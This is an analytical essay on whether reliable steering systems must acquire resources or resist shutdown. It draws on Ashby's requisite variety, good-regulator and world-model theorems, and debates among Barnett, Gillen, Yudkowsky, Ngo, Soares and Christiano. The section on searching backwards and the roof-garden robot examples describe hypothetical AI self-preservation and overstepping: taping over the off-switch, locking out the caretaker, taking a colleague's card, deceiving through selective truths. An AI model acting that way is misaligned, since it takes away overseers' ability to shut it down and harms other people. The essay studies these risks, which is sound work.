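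This supports part of the argument, since behaviour that protects a system can arise without foresight or any value placed on survival, but it isn't evidence of expansion. Some disturbances made a pattern grow without limit, scattering active cells across the grid. Cool and colleagues counted these "explosions" as failures to recover because the original pattern had gone. Lenia also has no fuel or building material to collect, so these experiments could not have revealed a tendency to stockpile.

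### How long does a finite basin last?

Defenders might say that any finite basin will fail eventually, so a system that never strengthens its position can't be reliable. A simple model of noise shows how long "eventually" can be. A particle sits at the bottom of a well while random pushes jostle it. Its position *x* changes according to:

d*x* = −*V*′(*x*) d*t* + *σ* d*W*

Here *V* is the height of the landscape, so the first term pulls the particle downhill. The second term is the noise, with strength *σ*. If the particle has to climb a height Δ*V* to get out, and the noise is weak, its mean escape time is approximately:

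mean escape time ≈ *C* × exp(2Δ*V*/*σ*²)

*A comparative study of stochastic resonance for a model with two pathways* (2018) gives the exponential in this form. *Kramers' law* (Berglund, 2011) reviews the proofs and explains that *C* depends on how sharply the landscape curves at the bottom of the well and at the point of escape. One can derive the formula by dividing time into intervals and treating each as a new attempt to escape, with the same tiny chance of success. Deepening the well slightly makes each attempt much less likely to succeed.

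If *C* is one minute, the mean escape times are as follows.

| Exponent 2Δ*V*/*σ*² | Mean escape time |
|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 hours |
| 10 | 15 days |
| 15 | 6 years |
| 20 | 920 years |

Raising the exponent from 5 to 10 multiplies the mean escape time by *e*⁵, or about 148, and each further increase of 5 does so again. High reliability over a fixed period also requires only a modest exponent. Escape times roughly follow an exponential distribution, so a 99 per cent chance of staying in the well for a given period requires a mean escape time about 100 times as long as that period. This takes an exponent of about 17.8 for one year and 31.6 for a million years, which is less than twice as much.

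Width matters much less than depth in this model. Stretching the well to ten times its width without deepening it makes the curves gentler and multiplies *C* by 100, which has the same effect as adding 4.6 to the exponent.

The mean escape time is very sensitive to noise because the exponent depends on *σ* squared. If *σ* doubles, an exponent of 20 falls to 5, and the mean escape time falls from 920 years to a few hours. The particle may therefore stay reliably in the well in one environment and escape almost at once in a noisier one. But as long as the noise stays low enough for the well's depth, the particle can remain there for a very long time without the well getting any deeper.

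### Where expansion does follow

The argument is stronger when the target has no upper bound, when the system must hold the target forever, or when disturbances have no maximum size.

Flint came across the first while answering another of Filan's questions, whether a person's liver is optimizing for the person's income. He answered that the optimizing system is the whole person together with the economy, and remarked in passing that a bank balance has no upper bound. The system therefore tends toward a higher balance without ever reaching a final state. Unlike the tree, it can always use more resources, as long as they bring in more money than they cost.

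A reader raised a related objection with the example of someone who wants to travel as fast as possible. The traveller has no target set of states, because a higher speed would always be better. The reader proposed describing optimization as a robust tendency to increase some quantity. Flint worried at first that any system would count as an optimizer of some quantity, but after further discussion he thought a version of the idea might work. The objection matters here because replacing the target set with a quantity to increase removes the natural stopping point. This can happen even when the quantity has an upper limit. The agent that wants to keep a button pressed can only raise a probability towards 1, yet it uses up one star after another to do so.

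Growth can also be the outcome itself. The same reader mentioned Ramana Kumar's example of a large black hole in the middle of a galaxy, which draws in matter and grows. Flint agreed that this is an optimizing system by his definition, although he added that a black hole doesn't respond to obstacles in any meaningful way. The black hole accumulates matter because its dynamics lead there, which doesn't show that systems with other targets accumulate things as a means of reaching them.

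The second case is a target that a system must hold indefinitely. Suppose the chance of escape from the basin in year *n* is *e* to the power −*a*ₙ, where *a*ₙ is the strength of the system's protection that year. If *a*ₙ stays at 20, the system will very probably hold the target for the next century, but its chance of holding it forever is zero. To have any chance of holding it forever, the system must keep the sum of all its future yearly risks finite, which requires its protection to increase without limit. The argument for expansion is therefore valid in this case.

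The increase can be very slow, though. If *a*ₙ = 5 + 2 ln *n*, the yearly risks add up to only about 0.011, and the system has a 98.9 per cent chance of lasting for ever. Its protection would be 18.8 after a thousand years and 32.6 after a million. How much matter or power this would take depends on how much is needed to raise *a*ₙ, which the model does not specify. A finite record of success also can't show that a system has such a chance of lasting for ever. *Defining optimization* raises the possibility that optimization is always temporary in physical systems, since many of them eventually pass through all the states available to them.

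In the third case, disturbances have no largest size, and the tolerance a system needs depends on how quickly large ones become rare. Suppose that one shock arrives each day and the system recovers completely before the next. If the chance of a shock larger than *R* is *e*⁻ᴿ, a system that tolerates shocks up to size 12.8 survives for a thousand years on average, and one that tolerates shocks up to 17.4 survives for 100,000. If the chance falls only as 1/*R*², the same survival times require tolerances of about 600 and 6,000. Surviving a hundred times longer then takes ten times the tolerance, so a system that had to last a very long time among such shocks might need enormous reserves.

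Even then, a system has alternatives to building up its own strength. In the escape-time model, halving the noise raises the exponent as much as making the well four times as deep, so moving somewhere sheltered may achieve more than growing. A system could also remove the source of the noise. If that source is people, removing it could harm them as much as stockpiling resources would.

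## Does regulating more disturbances require growing capacity?

A steerer may have to cope with many different disturbances as well as large ones. In the 1950s W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and a founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), showed that a regulator facing more kinds of disturbance can need a wider range of responses. This result, his law of requisite variety, would give reliable steerers a reason to expand if a wider range of responses meant more resources or power.

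### The law of requisite variety

Suppose an automatic ferry is heading for a landing stage. On each crossing, wind and current push it off course by a whole number of metres, between 4 left (−4) and 4 right (+4). The autopilot measures this drift and applies one of three corrections: 3 metres left, none, or 3 metres right. The table shows where the ferry lands relative to the centre of the stage, with the landing point nearest the centre in bold.

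| Drift | 3 left | No correction | 3 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | −7 | −4 | **−1** |
| −3 | −6 | −3 | **0** |
| −2 | −5 | −2 | **1** |
| −1 | −4 | **−1** | 2 |
| 0 | −3 | **0** | 3 |
| 1 | −2 | **1** | 4 |
| 2 | **−1** | 2 | 5 |
| 3 | **0** | 3 | 6 |
| 4 | **1** | 4 | 7 |

If the autopilot always picks the bold entry, the nine drifts lead to only three landing points. No other rule could lead to fewer. Under any one correction, different drifts lead to different landing points, so no landing point appears twice in a column. The table has three columns, so each landing point appears at most three times and can result from at most three drifts. The nine drifts must therefore lead to at least three landing points.

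The same reasoning applies whenever no single response gives the same outcome for two different disturbances. With *d* disturbances and *r* responses, there are at least *d*/*r* different outcomes, so keeping to a single outcome requires at least as many responses as disturbances. The ferry would need nine corrections, one for each drift, to land at the centre every time.

A regulator with enough responses can still fail if they are the wrong ones. Ashby's own illustration also has nine disturbances and three responses, but its outcomes are arranged so that even the best choice of responses leaves five different outcomes instead of three.

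Ashby usually measured variety as a logarithm, which turns the division into a subtraction:

*V*(O) ≥ *V*(D) − *V*(R)

Here *V*(D), *V*(R) and *V*(O) are the logarithms of the numbers of disturbances, responses and outcomes, measured in bits when the base is 2. The nine drifts have 3.17 bits of variety and the three corrections have 1.58, so the outcomes must have at least 1.58 bits, or three landing points.

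Another version takes account of how often each disturbance occurs. It replaces variety with entropy, *H*, which in information theory is the average uncertainty about a quantity:

*H*(O) ≥ *H*(D) + *H*(R | D) − *H*(R)

The term *H*(R | D) is the uncertainty about the response that remains once the disturbance is known. It is zero if the regulator always responds to a given disturbance in the same way. Random variation in the responses therefore does not improve regulation. The formula assumes that, for a given response, the outcome is at least as uncertain as the disturbance.

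As with the spare parts, the capacity a steerer needs depends on how reliable it has to be. Its reliability also depends heavily on how often each disturbance occurs. Suppose the ferry has no drift on 92 per cent of crossings and each of the other eight drifts on 1 per cent. It still needs nine corrections to land at the centre every time, but it lands there 92 per cent of the time with no corrections and 94 per cent of the time with the three in the table.

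### What variety measures

Variety is a count of distinct responses and doesn't measure matter, energy or control over others. In one of Ashby's examples, a press photographer with twenty subjects that differ in distance and brightness needs a camera with at least twenty settings. That camera need not be bigger than one with ten. A combination lock with four dials has 10,000 settings and fits in a pocket, while a much larger sluice gate that is either open or shut has two.

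The equipment a regulator needs can also grow much more slowly than the number of disturbances. If each disturbance is a combination of separate problems, and one on-off switch deals with each problem, twenty switches can handle more than a million combinations, and each extra switch doubles that number. Ashby set a similar exercise about an insect that faces ten dangers, each of which may or may not be present in any second. The dangers can combine in 1,024 ways, but keeping track of them takes only 10 bits a second. The insect's optic nerve has 100 fibres that each carry 20 bits a second, for a total of 2,000 bits a second.

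Power over other people doesn't automatically add variety either. Ashby argued that Hitler's control over Germany, often described as total, amounted in this sense to one man-power and no more, though he added that the claim needed testing. A ruler can take in only so much information and give only so many different orders. Counting his officials as part of the regulator would add their capacity to his, but they would also have to coordinate their responses.

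A regulator needs enough power as well as enough variety. A heater with a thousand settings will not keep a house warm if its highest setting is too weak for the winter. But the law concerns the number of different disturbances, not their size, so it implies nothing about this kind of shortage. Still, extra responses have to exist in some physical form, so defenders of the argument can fairly say that greater variety usually requires some resources.

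A regulator needs only limited capacity if it faces a limited set of disturbances. If the ferry meets the same nine drifts on every crossing, it never needs more than nine corrections. Ashby pointed out that most disturbances are repetitive. The cough reflex, for example, clears dust from the airway throughout a lifetime without needing a new response for each particle.

### Ways of coping with too much variety

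A regulator with too few responses has other options. One is passive buffering, which absorbs differences between disturbances before any active response is necessary. Ashby contrasted a tortoise, whose shell reduces many kinds of blow to nothing much, with a fencer who wears no armour and has to watch and parry every thrust. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an online reference article, includes buffering as an extra term, *K*:

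*V*(O) ≥ *V*(D) − *V*(R) − *K*

Suppose the landing stage has guide rails that bring any ferry arriving within a metre of the centre to the centre. The three corrections are now enough for all nine drifts. Here *K* is 1.58 bits, which equals the autopilot's shortfall.

The ferry's options differ in what they would add to the system.

| Way of coping | On the ferry | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| More responses | Fit a rudder with finer settings | Equipment or software |
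| Buffering | Put guide rails at the stage | A fixed structure |
| A looser target | Accept any landing within a metre | Nothing |
| Finding a pattern | Discover that only drifts of −3, 0 and 3 occur | Knowledge |
| Avoidance | Cross only in calm water | Nothing, but crossings are rarer |
| Removal at the source | Dam the river | Control over the surroundings |

Removing disturbances at the source most resembles the expansion that worries writers on AI, especially when the source is other people. But it can be as modest as closing a window. It can also create new disturbances. For example, a dam needs maintenance, and people downstream may object to it. Adding responses is a milder form of expansion, and it stops being necessary once the responses match the disturbances.

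Finding a pattern was the option that interested Ashby most. The number of disturbances may look overwhelming only because the regulator treats related disturbances as independent. He thought that when a regulator can't increase its capacity or lower its standards, finding such a pattern may be the only way it can succeed.

A regulator may also fail. Ashby remarked that an organism that can't regulate its environment dies, and that this is extremely common. The law describes what successful regulation requires, but it gives no reason to expect that a system with too few responses will acquire more.

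### When new disturbances keep arriving

Defenders can reasonably reject the assumption of a fixed list of disturbances, because new machines, diseases, laws and competitors keep appearing. If the number of possible drifts grew from nine to 90 while the autopilot still had three corrections, at least 30 landing points would remain. A steerer that has to keep hitting a narrow target in such a world would eventually need more responses, or one of the other ways of coping. This argument for growth is valid, and it doesn't assume that the steerer maximizes anything.

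How much growth it supports is less clear. A new disturbance may not require a new response. A thermostat fitted in 1960 can cope with the heat from a modern computer because it responds to the room's temperature, whatever the cause. Old disturbances also disappear, which frees capacity for new ones. If the number of combinations doubles every year, the controller may need only one extra switch a year, since each on/off switch doubles the number of possible settings.

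Other agents strengthen the case for growing capacity, because they can choose which disturbance to cause. Suppose a security system can stop 99 of the 100 known ways of breaking in. It succeeds 99 per cent of the time against burglars who choose a method at random, but fails every time against one who has discovered the gap. Closing the gap gives that burglar a reason to invent a 101st method. If each side keeps responding to what the other adds, neither can stay safe with a fixed capacity.

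One of Ashby's exercises suggests how much capacity regulation can require. A general faces ten enemy divisions, each of which can vary its manoeuvres by a million bits a day. Ten signallers, each sending 120 bits a minute for eight hours, can bring the general 576,000 bits a day, less than 6 per cent of the total. The general would need 174 signallers just to learn of every manoeuvre, before responding to any. But a general who only has to hold one bridge can ignore most manoeuvres, and a truce might end most of them. The pressure to grow capacity comes from opponents who adapt, and it weakens when the target is narrow or the other side has no reason to interfere.

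### Precise regulation with fixed machinery

The thermostat copes with unfamiliar causes because it waits for an error and then corrects it. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) contrasts this with regulation that responds directly to the cause. A centre in a cow's brain makes the body produce more heat, but only after the blood cools. Nerves in the skin can detect cold air sooner, so the cow starts to produce more heat before its blood temperature falls. Conant and Ashby considered correction by error inferior because some error must always occur. But correction by error has an advantage in an open-ended world, because the regulator doesn't have to recognize the cause.

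The bacterium *Escherichia coli* is a well-studied example. It navigates by sensing changes in the concentration of nutrients and other chemicals, a process called chemotaxis. A rise in concentration changes the activity of its signalling system, but if the new concentration stays constant, the activity returns to its resting level, and the cell can then detect the next change. *Autonomous and Assisted Control for Synthetic Microbiology* explains that the receptors become less sensitive as nutrient levels rise, so the cell can sense changes over a wide range of concentrations without saturating its response.

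Yi and colleagues traced this recovery to integral feedback, as *A biomolecular proportional integral controller based on feedback regulations of protein level* recounts. An integral controller adds up its past errors and uses the running total as its correction. In a simplified version, the activity *A* depends on the chemical signal *L* and a stored correction *m*:

*A* = 10 + *m* − *L*

next *m* = *m* + 0.5 × (10 − *A*)

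The resting activity is 10. If *L* jumps from 0 to 4, the activity falls to 6, then recovers to 8, 9 and 9.5. If *L* jumps to 8 instead, the activity falls to 2, then recovers to 6, 8 and 9. The correction stops changing only when the error is zero, so the activity returns to exactly 10 for any constant signal within the controller's range.

This is consistent with the law of requisite variety, because *m* settles at 4 in one case and at 8 in the other. One mechanism produces a different correction for each signal. In the bacterium, the correction consists of methyl groups, small chemical tags that enzymes add to the receptors or remove. *Optimal Noise Filtering in the Chemotactic Response of Escherichia coli* found that the system's central properties depend only on this tagging process, so the rest of the signalling pathway can vary without upsetting the adaptation. The receptors can hold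 only so many tags, so the range is finite, but the cell doesn't need to build a larger controller each time the concentration changes.

*Evolutionary Stability of Small Molecular Regulatory Networks That Exhibit Near-Perfect Adaptation* suggests that strictly perfect adaptation may be extremely rare and that near-perfect adaptation may be good enough for a living cell. *Limits of Feedback Control in Bacterial Chemotaxis* (Dufour, Fu and colleagues, 2014) points out that the guarantee of perfect adaptation applies when the signal stays constant, but a swimming cell keeps changing the signal it senses and may operate well away from its resting level.

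The cell also uses energy, and chemotaxis helps it reach food, so the bacterium as a whole does gather resources. The example illustrates only that holding one quantity steady against a wide range of disturbances doesn't require the regulator itself to grow.

### Must a good regulator contain a model?

A regulator that chooses the right response to each disturbance seems to need some knowledge of what it regulates. Conant and Ashby set out to prove this but proved a more limited result. People often quote their paper's title as if it were the theorem.

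Conant and Ashby assumed that a regulator and the system it regulates jointly determine an outcome. They called a regulator optimal if it gives that outcome the lowest possible entropy. All the responses that an optimal regulator uses in a given state of the system must lead to the same outcome. If some led to outcome A and others to outcome B, the regulator could lower the entropy by always producing, in that state, whichever of the two is more common overall. It can therefore drop all but one of those responses and do just as well. The simplest optimal regulator is then a rule that assigns one response to each state, and Conant and Ashby counted such a rule as a model of the system.

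By this definition, the bold entries in the ferry's table are a model of the river. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, objects that most people mean much more by a model, such as a reconstruction of the system's variables and structure. He also observes that the proof assumes the regulator has perfect information about the system's state, so the regulator has nothing to reconstruct. Conant and Ashby acknowledged that some optimal regulators are not models, although they considered these unnecessarily complex.

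People still draw stronger conclusions from the title. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), a critique of computational theories of mind, grants that regulation requires an internal model and describes a thermostat as containing a model of room temperature. Whether a thermostat does contain one depends on how simple something can be and still count as a model.

In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) proved a version that covers every good regulator, including ones that can't fully observe their surroundings. They call a system a good regulator if, from some set of starting states, it and its environment stay within acceptable limits indefinitely. An observer can then interpret the regulator's internal state as a belief about which states the environment might be in, and this belief changes consistently as new information arrives.

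But the belief may be trivial. Virgo and colleagues give the example of a doorstop, which has only one internal state. An observer can attribute to it the unchanging belief that the door is in one of the acceptable positions. A detective who rules out suspects one by one is at the other extreme, because her internal state changes with what she finds. The theorem covers both, so we can't infer from good regulation alone which kind of system we have.

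Wentworth identifies conditions under which a regulator must store a model. It has to make optimal decisions, and it has to receive information in at least two stages, first about the state of the world and then about which of many problems it has to solve. Storing information takes resources, so the regulator keeps as little as it can. If the possible problems are varied enough, that minimum is equivalent to the full set of probabilities it should assign to states of the world. For example, someone packing for an unknown destination has to remember more about the weather than someone who knows where she is going.

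### Agents that generalize

More recent theorems replace optimality, which is a demanding condition, with a limit on how often the agent fails. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) consider an agent that can pursue many goals, each of which may involve a sequence of steps. For every goal of up to *n* steps, its chance of success must be at least (1 − *δ*) times the best possible chance. If the best policy would succeed 80 per cent of the time and *δ* is 0.1, the agent must succeed at least 72 per cent of the time.

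Richens and colleagues also assume that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can see which state it is in and get from any state to any other, and that the probabilities of what happens after each action never change. They call an estimate of those probabilities a world model, and prove that someone can recover one by observing only how the agent responds to different goals.

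The method works like a series of bets. Suppose a door opens on 70 per cent of a robot's pushes. An experimenter asks the robot either to press a red button and then get the door to open at most *k* times in 100 pushes, or to press a blue button and then get it to open more than *k* times. A competent robot presses blue when *k* is 20 and red when *k* is 95. As the experimenter raises *k*, the robot switches from blue to red near 70, which shows roughly how often the door opens.

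The estimate of a probability *P* has an error of at most:

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)))

A goal with 100 pushes has 201 steps, because each push counts as two and the button as one. With *P* = 0.7 and *δ* = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.05. If the robot achieves only half the best possible success rate, the maximum error rises to about 0.065. So even an agent that is far from optimal must encode accurate information about its surroundings, provided it can handle long sequences.

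Richens and colleagues also tested agents that violated the theorem's assumptions by failing completely at some goals. In a random environment with 20 states and five actions, the researchers could still recover the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and observe only part of their environment, and shows that a smaller collection of goals is enough. For agents that randomize, the proof requires *δ* to be below one half.

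These theorems don't cover every system that steers outcomes. A thermostat has only one target, so we can't learn much about a house from how the thermostat would pursue other targets. Richens and colleagues prove that even an optimal agent doesn't have to encode any of the probabilities if its goals concern only the next step.

An earlier theorem is closer to robust steering because it varies the environment instead of the goal. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) showed that an agent must have learned a causal model if it can adapt to a large enough set of changes in how its environment works. This result, too, requires only that the agent's performance stay within a fixed distance of the best. A person who always sees a barometer fall before a storm can use it to pursue many goals without knowing whether the barometer causes the storm. But if someone else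 starts tampering with the barometer, she needs to know that it doesn't cause the storm.

The defenders have some support here, because anything that generalizes this widely must have obtained a good deal of information, and Bostrom's list of convergent instrumental goals includes better cognition. Richens and colleagues add that where nobody can learn an adequate model in advance, an agent will have to keep learning as it acts, which may take sensors, experiments and computing time. But the theorems establish only that the agent has the information. A developer may have supplied all of it during training, and an agent that copies information doesn't take it away from anyone else.

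An accurate world model is useful for almost any goal, and a sufficiently broad one would include where to find money, how to get more computing power and what happens when someone switches the agent off. An agent that planned with such a model could discover that these things affect whether it reaches its target. However, Richens and colleagues stress that their proof shows only that an agent's policy encodes a model, not that the agent plans with it.

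## Does solving hard problems require a search that finds these strategies?

According to one argument, an agent can solve sufficiently hard problems only by using its model of the world to search through possible courses of action. The search will turn up acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown because these help solve the problem. On this view, the danger comes from the difficulty of the problem, and it matters little whether the system has anything like ambition.

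### Why stored answers run out

In *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes*, Barnett and Gillen (2024) call a task hard if only a tiny fraction of possible action sequences would succeed, people can specify it only by its outcome, and it brings varied obstacles unlike any the system met in training. Their main example is curing cancer, and they also suggest the Apollo programme, the Human Genome Project and the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. They don't count writing simple code as hard, and they accept that an AI can do it safely.

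An AI could bake a cake by following an exact recipe or by finding its own steps. The recipe is no help if the oven breaks, so an AI that still has to produce a cake must work out what to do about the oven. Nobody has a recipe for curing cancer, so people can only describe what success would look like.

Barnett and Gillen argue that a system can't store an answer to every obstacle in a task like this. It is more efficient to work out a way around each obstacle when it appears. To do that, the system must be able to recognize which actions lead to the outcome. It will therefore behave like someone who chooses actions for their results, which they call being approximately consequentialist.

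Suppose a project has 30 stages, and each can go wrong in ten ways. If the remedy for a fault is the same whatever happened earlier, 300 stored remedies are enough. If it depends on what happened earlier, stored plans may have to cover 10³⁰ possible histories, far too many to store, while a system that deals with faults as they arise has only 30 problems to solve. The case for working out remedies on the spot is therefore strong when they depend on one another, or when faults appear that nobody had listed. Research is often like this because the result of one experiment determines which one is worth doing next.

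Some of the searching may also have happened long before the system acts. In a 2021 exchange with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, Yudkowsky discussed how a cat catches mice. Much of the cat's skill consists of stored patterns, which all serve to catch mice because evolution and the cat's own failures adjusted them. Yudkowsky thought that people have spaceships and cats don't partly because people search more explicitly. So a steerer can do without much search in the conditions that shaped it, but it will probably need to search to succeed far outside them.

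### Goals about outcomes and goals about actions

Barnett and Gillen define a consequentialist goal using mutual information. MI(*x*; *y* | *z*) measures how much learning *x* would reduce someone's uncertainty about *y*, if they already knew *z*. Let *a* be the system's early actions, *s* the relevant facts about the world some time later, and *g* whether the system achieved its goal. The goal is consequentialist if, for some small number *ε*:

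MI(*a*; *g* | *s*) ≤ *ε*

In other words, someone who knows how things turned out learns almost nothing more about success by finding out what the system did.

A robot has to water a roof garden behind a locked door, which it can open with its own key card or a colleague's. If the goal is only damp soil at noon, the state of the soil determines whether the robot succeeded, so the mutual information is zero. But success might also require the robot to use its own card. If the robot always waters the plants, is equally likely to use either card, and leaves no sign in the soil of which one it used, then damp soil leaves a 50% chance that it succeeded, and learning which card it used removes one bit of uncertainty.

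The rule about the card is what Barnett and Gillen call a constraint. If *c* is whether the system kept to the constraint, and *s*₀ describes the early states of the world, then:

MI(*s*; *c* | *a*, *s*₀) ≤ *ε*

Here, someone who knows what the system did at the start learns almost nothing more from the eventual outcome. Many goals combine a required outcome with limits on the actions used to reach it. Winning at chess, for example, means reaching checkmate while making only legal moves.

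The definition of a consequentialist goal is easy to satisfy. For example, "the room is at 20 degrees at six o'clock" meets it because we can check the result with a thermometer, whatever the boiler did. A thermostat can therefore have such a goal without searching for or acquiring anything. The definition only classifies goals, and the argument depends mainly on the separate claim that new obstacles require new strategies.

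Barnett and Gillen do not assume that the AI chooses optimally, and they treat goal-directedness as a matter of degree. For example, a walking robot may recover from a gentle poke but not from being knocked over. They say that their assumptions are too weak to show that the AI would be roughly a utility maximizer. They also do not rule out constraints, so an AI that can do hard tasks need not pursue its goals by any means necessary.

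They worry that simple constraints have loopholes, and that a creative search will tend to find them. An AI that may not say anything false can still mislead people by choosing which truths to tell. A rule against leaving people with less accurate beliefs would close that loophole, but it is a rule about outcomes. This difficulty is serious for any constraint that blocks an effective route to the goal, but much less so for one that blocks nothing useful.

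They also argue by induction that an AI that has overcome a hundred obstacles on the way to some goal can probably overcome another of roughly the same kind. Their example is an AI that designs a fusion rocket by repeatedly having an idea, testing it and refining it. A hundred such successes are good evidence that the AI will solve the next engineering problem, but weaker evidence about how it would treat a supervisor who wanted to cancel the rocket, unless the supervisor counts as the same kind of obstacle.

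Soares thinks that a sufficiently general problem-solver would make no such distinction. When he wrote *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* in 2023, AI was poor at large, novel engineering projects and at planning a long series of books, and it showed little sign of wanting anything. Soares called the lack of ability and the lack of wanting more or less the same fact, and expected them to change together. He added that an AI's target might not be the one its developers had trained it to pursue, just as evolution favoured people who left many descendants, but people invented birth control.

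### Danger in the plan itself

In the 2021 exchange, Ngo proposed a planner with no goals of its own that would only write plans for hypothetical situations. Yudkowsky agreed that such a system was possible and might be somewhat safer. But he argued that someone could describe the real world to it as the hypothetical situation, and the resulting plans would be dangerous for the same reason as an agent's. He thought the danger came from what a plan had to accomplish, regardless of what kind of machine produced it.

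*What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a paraphrased conversation between the LessWrong writer Raemon and John Wentworth, makes a similar point about the search. Wentworth asks Raemon to imagine a list of all possible plans for curing cancer, ranked by how likely they are to work. He argues that most would fail, and that most of the rest would involve acquiring resources, usually in ways that are bad for people. This would be true before any agent chose a plan. Someone who asked an AI for 100 plans and expected half to be reasonable would be underestimating how rare good ones are.

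However, what is true of most plans depends on how we count them. Suppose a plan would cure cancer without taking anything from anyone, and ten optional steps could be added in any combination without spoiling it. This makes 1,024 versions. If three of the optional steps involve acquiring something, 896 of the versions include at least one acquisition, although none is necessary for the cure. A search that picked a working version at random would pick one with an acquisition seven times in eight, while a search for the shortest version would never do so. Wentworth has in mind a search for the version most likely to succeed, which would include whichever steps helped.

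In a comment on the conversation, Soares explained that people can't make a hard task safe just by reading the whole plan beforehand, because a complete plan would have to cover every surprise the world might produce. Even in chess, if the opponent has 30 possible replies at each of 40 moves, the plan needs 30⁴⁰ branches, or about 10⁵⁹. A usable plan therefore has to include an instruction to look at the new position and think again. People would then have to make sure that whatever does the thinking is safe, which they couldn't do by reading the instruction. Soares allowed that a cure for cancer might be an exception, because an enormous amount of fast trial and error might find one.

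### A search that works backwards

A search can come across the same few means repeatedly. One simple search method starts with the goal and lists what must be true for it to happen, then lists what must be true for each of those things, and continues until it reaches things that are already true. For example, suppose the roof-garden robot might get any of five jobs.

| Job | Charged battery | Still running | Key card | Needed only for this job |
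|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water the roof garden | Yes | Yes | Yes | Watering can |
| Take a parcel to the third floor | Yes | Yes | Yes | Parcel |
| Photograph the basement meter | Yes | Yes | Yes | Camera |
| Sort letters at its desk | Yes | Yes | No | Letters |
| Check a proof at its desk | Yes | Yes | No | Proof-checking program |

The charged battery and continued operation appear in all five rows, and the key card appears in three. Each of the other items appears only once. The three recurring items are the robot's convergent instrumental goals.

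Yet a condition can turn up in every search without adding any action to the plan. If the robot is already charged, running and holding its card, the plan needs no steps to meet those conditions. The plan for watering the roof garden is to fill the can, go upstairs and pour. Whether it also involves the off-switch or someone else's property depends on how the search works.

It depends partly on which actions the search can consider. If the robot can only drive, grip, pour, open doors and plug itself in, and its gripper can't reach the switch, no plan will involve disabling the switch, however long the search runs. An AI that can write any program or send any message has far more options, and its designers can't check them one by one.

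The search can also use only what its model of the world contains. If the model treats "still running" as a permanent fact, the search won't look for ways to keep the robot running. If the model includes the caretaker who switches the robot off at six every evening, the search can include ways to prevent that. But leaving details out of the model can also make the robot less safe. If the model records where the key cards are but not who owns them, the robot may take a colleague's card from the nearest desk because it is the closest.

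The result also depends on how the search scores plans. Suppose the caretaker occasionally comes early. The ordinary plan for watering the garden has six steps and a 95 per cent chance of success. A plan that begins by taping over the off-switch has seven steps and a 97 per cent chance. If the search accepts the shortest plan with at least a 90 per cent chance, it leaves the switch alone. If it picks the plan with the highest chance, it tapes over the switch. If it subtracts one percentage point for each step, the taping plan still scores higher, 90 to 89, but if it subtracts three, the ordinary plan does, 77 to 76. The search could also reject any plan that touches the switch, although it might then find that locking the caretaker out works just as well.

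Finally, the result depends on how far ahead the search looks. If the robot starts watering at three o'clock and finishes twenty minutes later, the search doesn't extend to the caretaker's usual visit. If the job is to keep the plants alive for a month, the search has to cover about thirty visits. A longer period also makes more acquisitions worthwhile. If a master card took ten minutes to get and saved two minutes per trip, getting it would waste eight minutes on a single trip but save fifty minutes overall across thirty trips.

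Hard tasks tend to require many possible actions, a detailed model of the world and a long planning horizon, and this is the strongest part of the argument from difficulty. A system that had to cure cancer by itself could not be as limited as the robot, so its search could probably find strategies that involve the off-switch or other people's money. Whether it chose them would still depend on how it scored its plans, which the difficulty of the task does not determine.

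### Is difficulty enough?

Ngo tested the argument by replacing "cure cancer" with other tasks, such as beating a chess grandmaster, proving the Riemann hypothesis, founding a billion-dollar company and taking over the galaxy. The argument has the same structure each time, yet chess programs beat grandmasters without harming anyone. Ngo guessed that the argument also failed for the Riemann hypothesis, and was willing to suppose that it worked for taking over the galaxy. He asked why curing cancer would be one of the dangerous tasks.

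Several readers replied that chess programs are safe because their programmers can describe every legal move and confine the search to those. That seems correct, but a harder game with equally clear rules would be safe for the same reason, so the explanation concerns the range of the search rather than the difficulty of the problem. Another reader proposed that tasks become more dangerous as they get both trickier and more entangled with the real world. Ngo accepted this but still saw no reason to put the threshold at one level rather than at half or twice that level.

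Ngo also faced the objection that an arbitrarily powerful optimizer would be unsafe even if its task were chess. If its only objective were to beat a grandmaster, it might collect more computers, guard its servers and drug its opponent. Ngo agreed that such a system would be dangerous, but he was asking about the first system able to do a given task. A more agentic system might do the task better, but that doesn't mean one is needed to do it very well.

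He argued that humans took over the world before solving the Riemann hypothesis because evolution shaped their intelligence more for building civilizations than for mathematics. An AI with a different history might acquire these abilities in the opposite order. One reader pointed out that people might have been less interested in the Riemann hypothesis, in which case the order is weak evidence of which task is harder.

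Yudkowsky expected the abilities to overlap more than Ngo did. He argued that an AI trained to drive only red cars would probably be able to drive blue ones too. Similarly, people prove theorems with skills they also use on tools and on other people. But Yudkowsky thought an AI trained to prove theorems might get further than most before it became able to take over the world. He also thought a fairly shallow system that relied on a huge number of memorized patterns might prove a theorem slightly beyond human reach.

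### Designing a plan and carrying it out

The AI researcher Paul Christiano objected to Soares's account of wanting. He argued that a system may be very good at saying which action would produce the most X without pursuing X. If the user asks about Y instead, it will use the same skill for Y. In 2023, language models could already suggest ways around obstacles when someone asked them to achieve a goal. If that counts as wanting, people can change what the model wants by changing their request, but arguments about the dangers of AI usually assume that they can't. Christiano thought Soares's case was persuasive largely because it switched between two meanings of "want".

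One of Soares's defenders replied that an AI that wants whatever its user asks for still wants something, and that whether people can see and control what it wants is a separate question. This is a fair defence of the claim in Soares's title, but it means the danger depends on people losing control of what the AI wants. Christiano thought this loss of control possible for a different reason. An AI that earns high rewards in training across many situations may come to want the reward, or something that reliably accompanies it.

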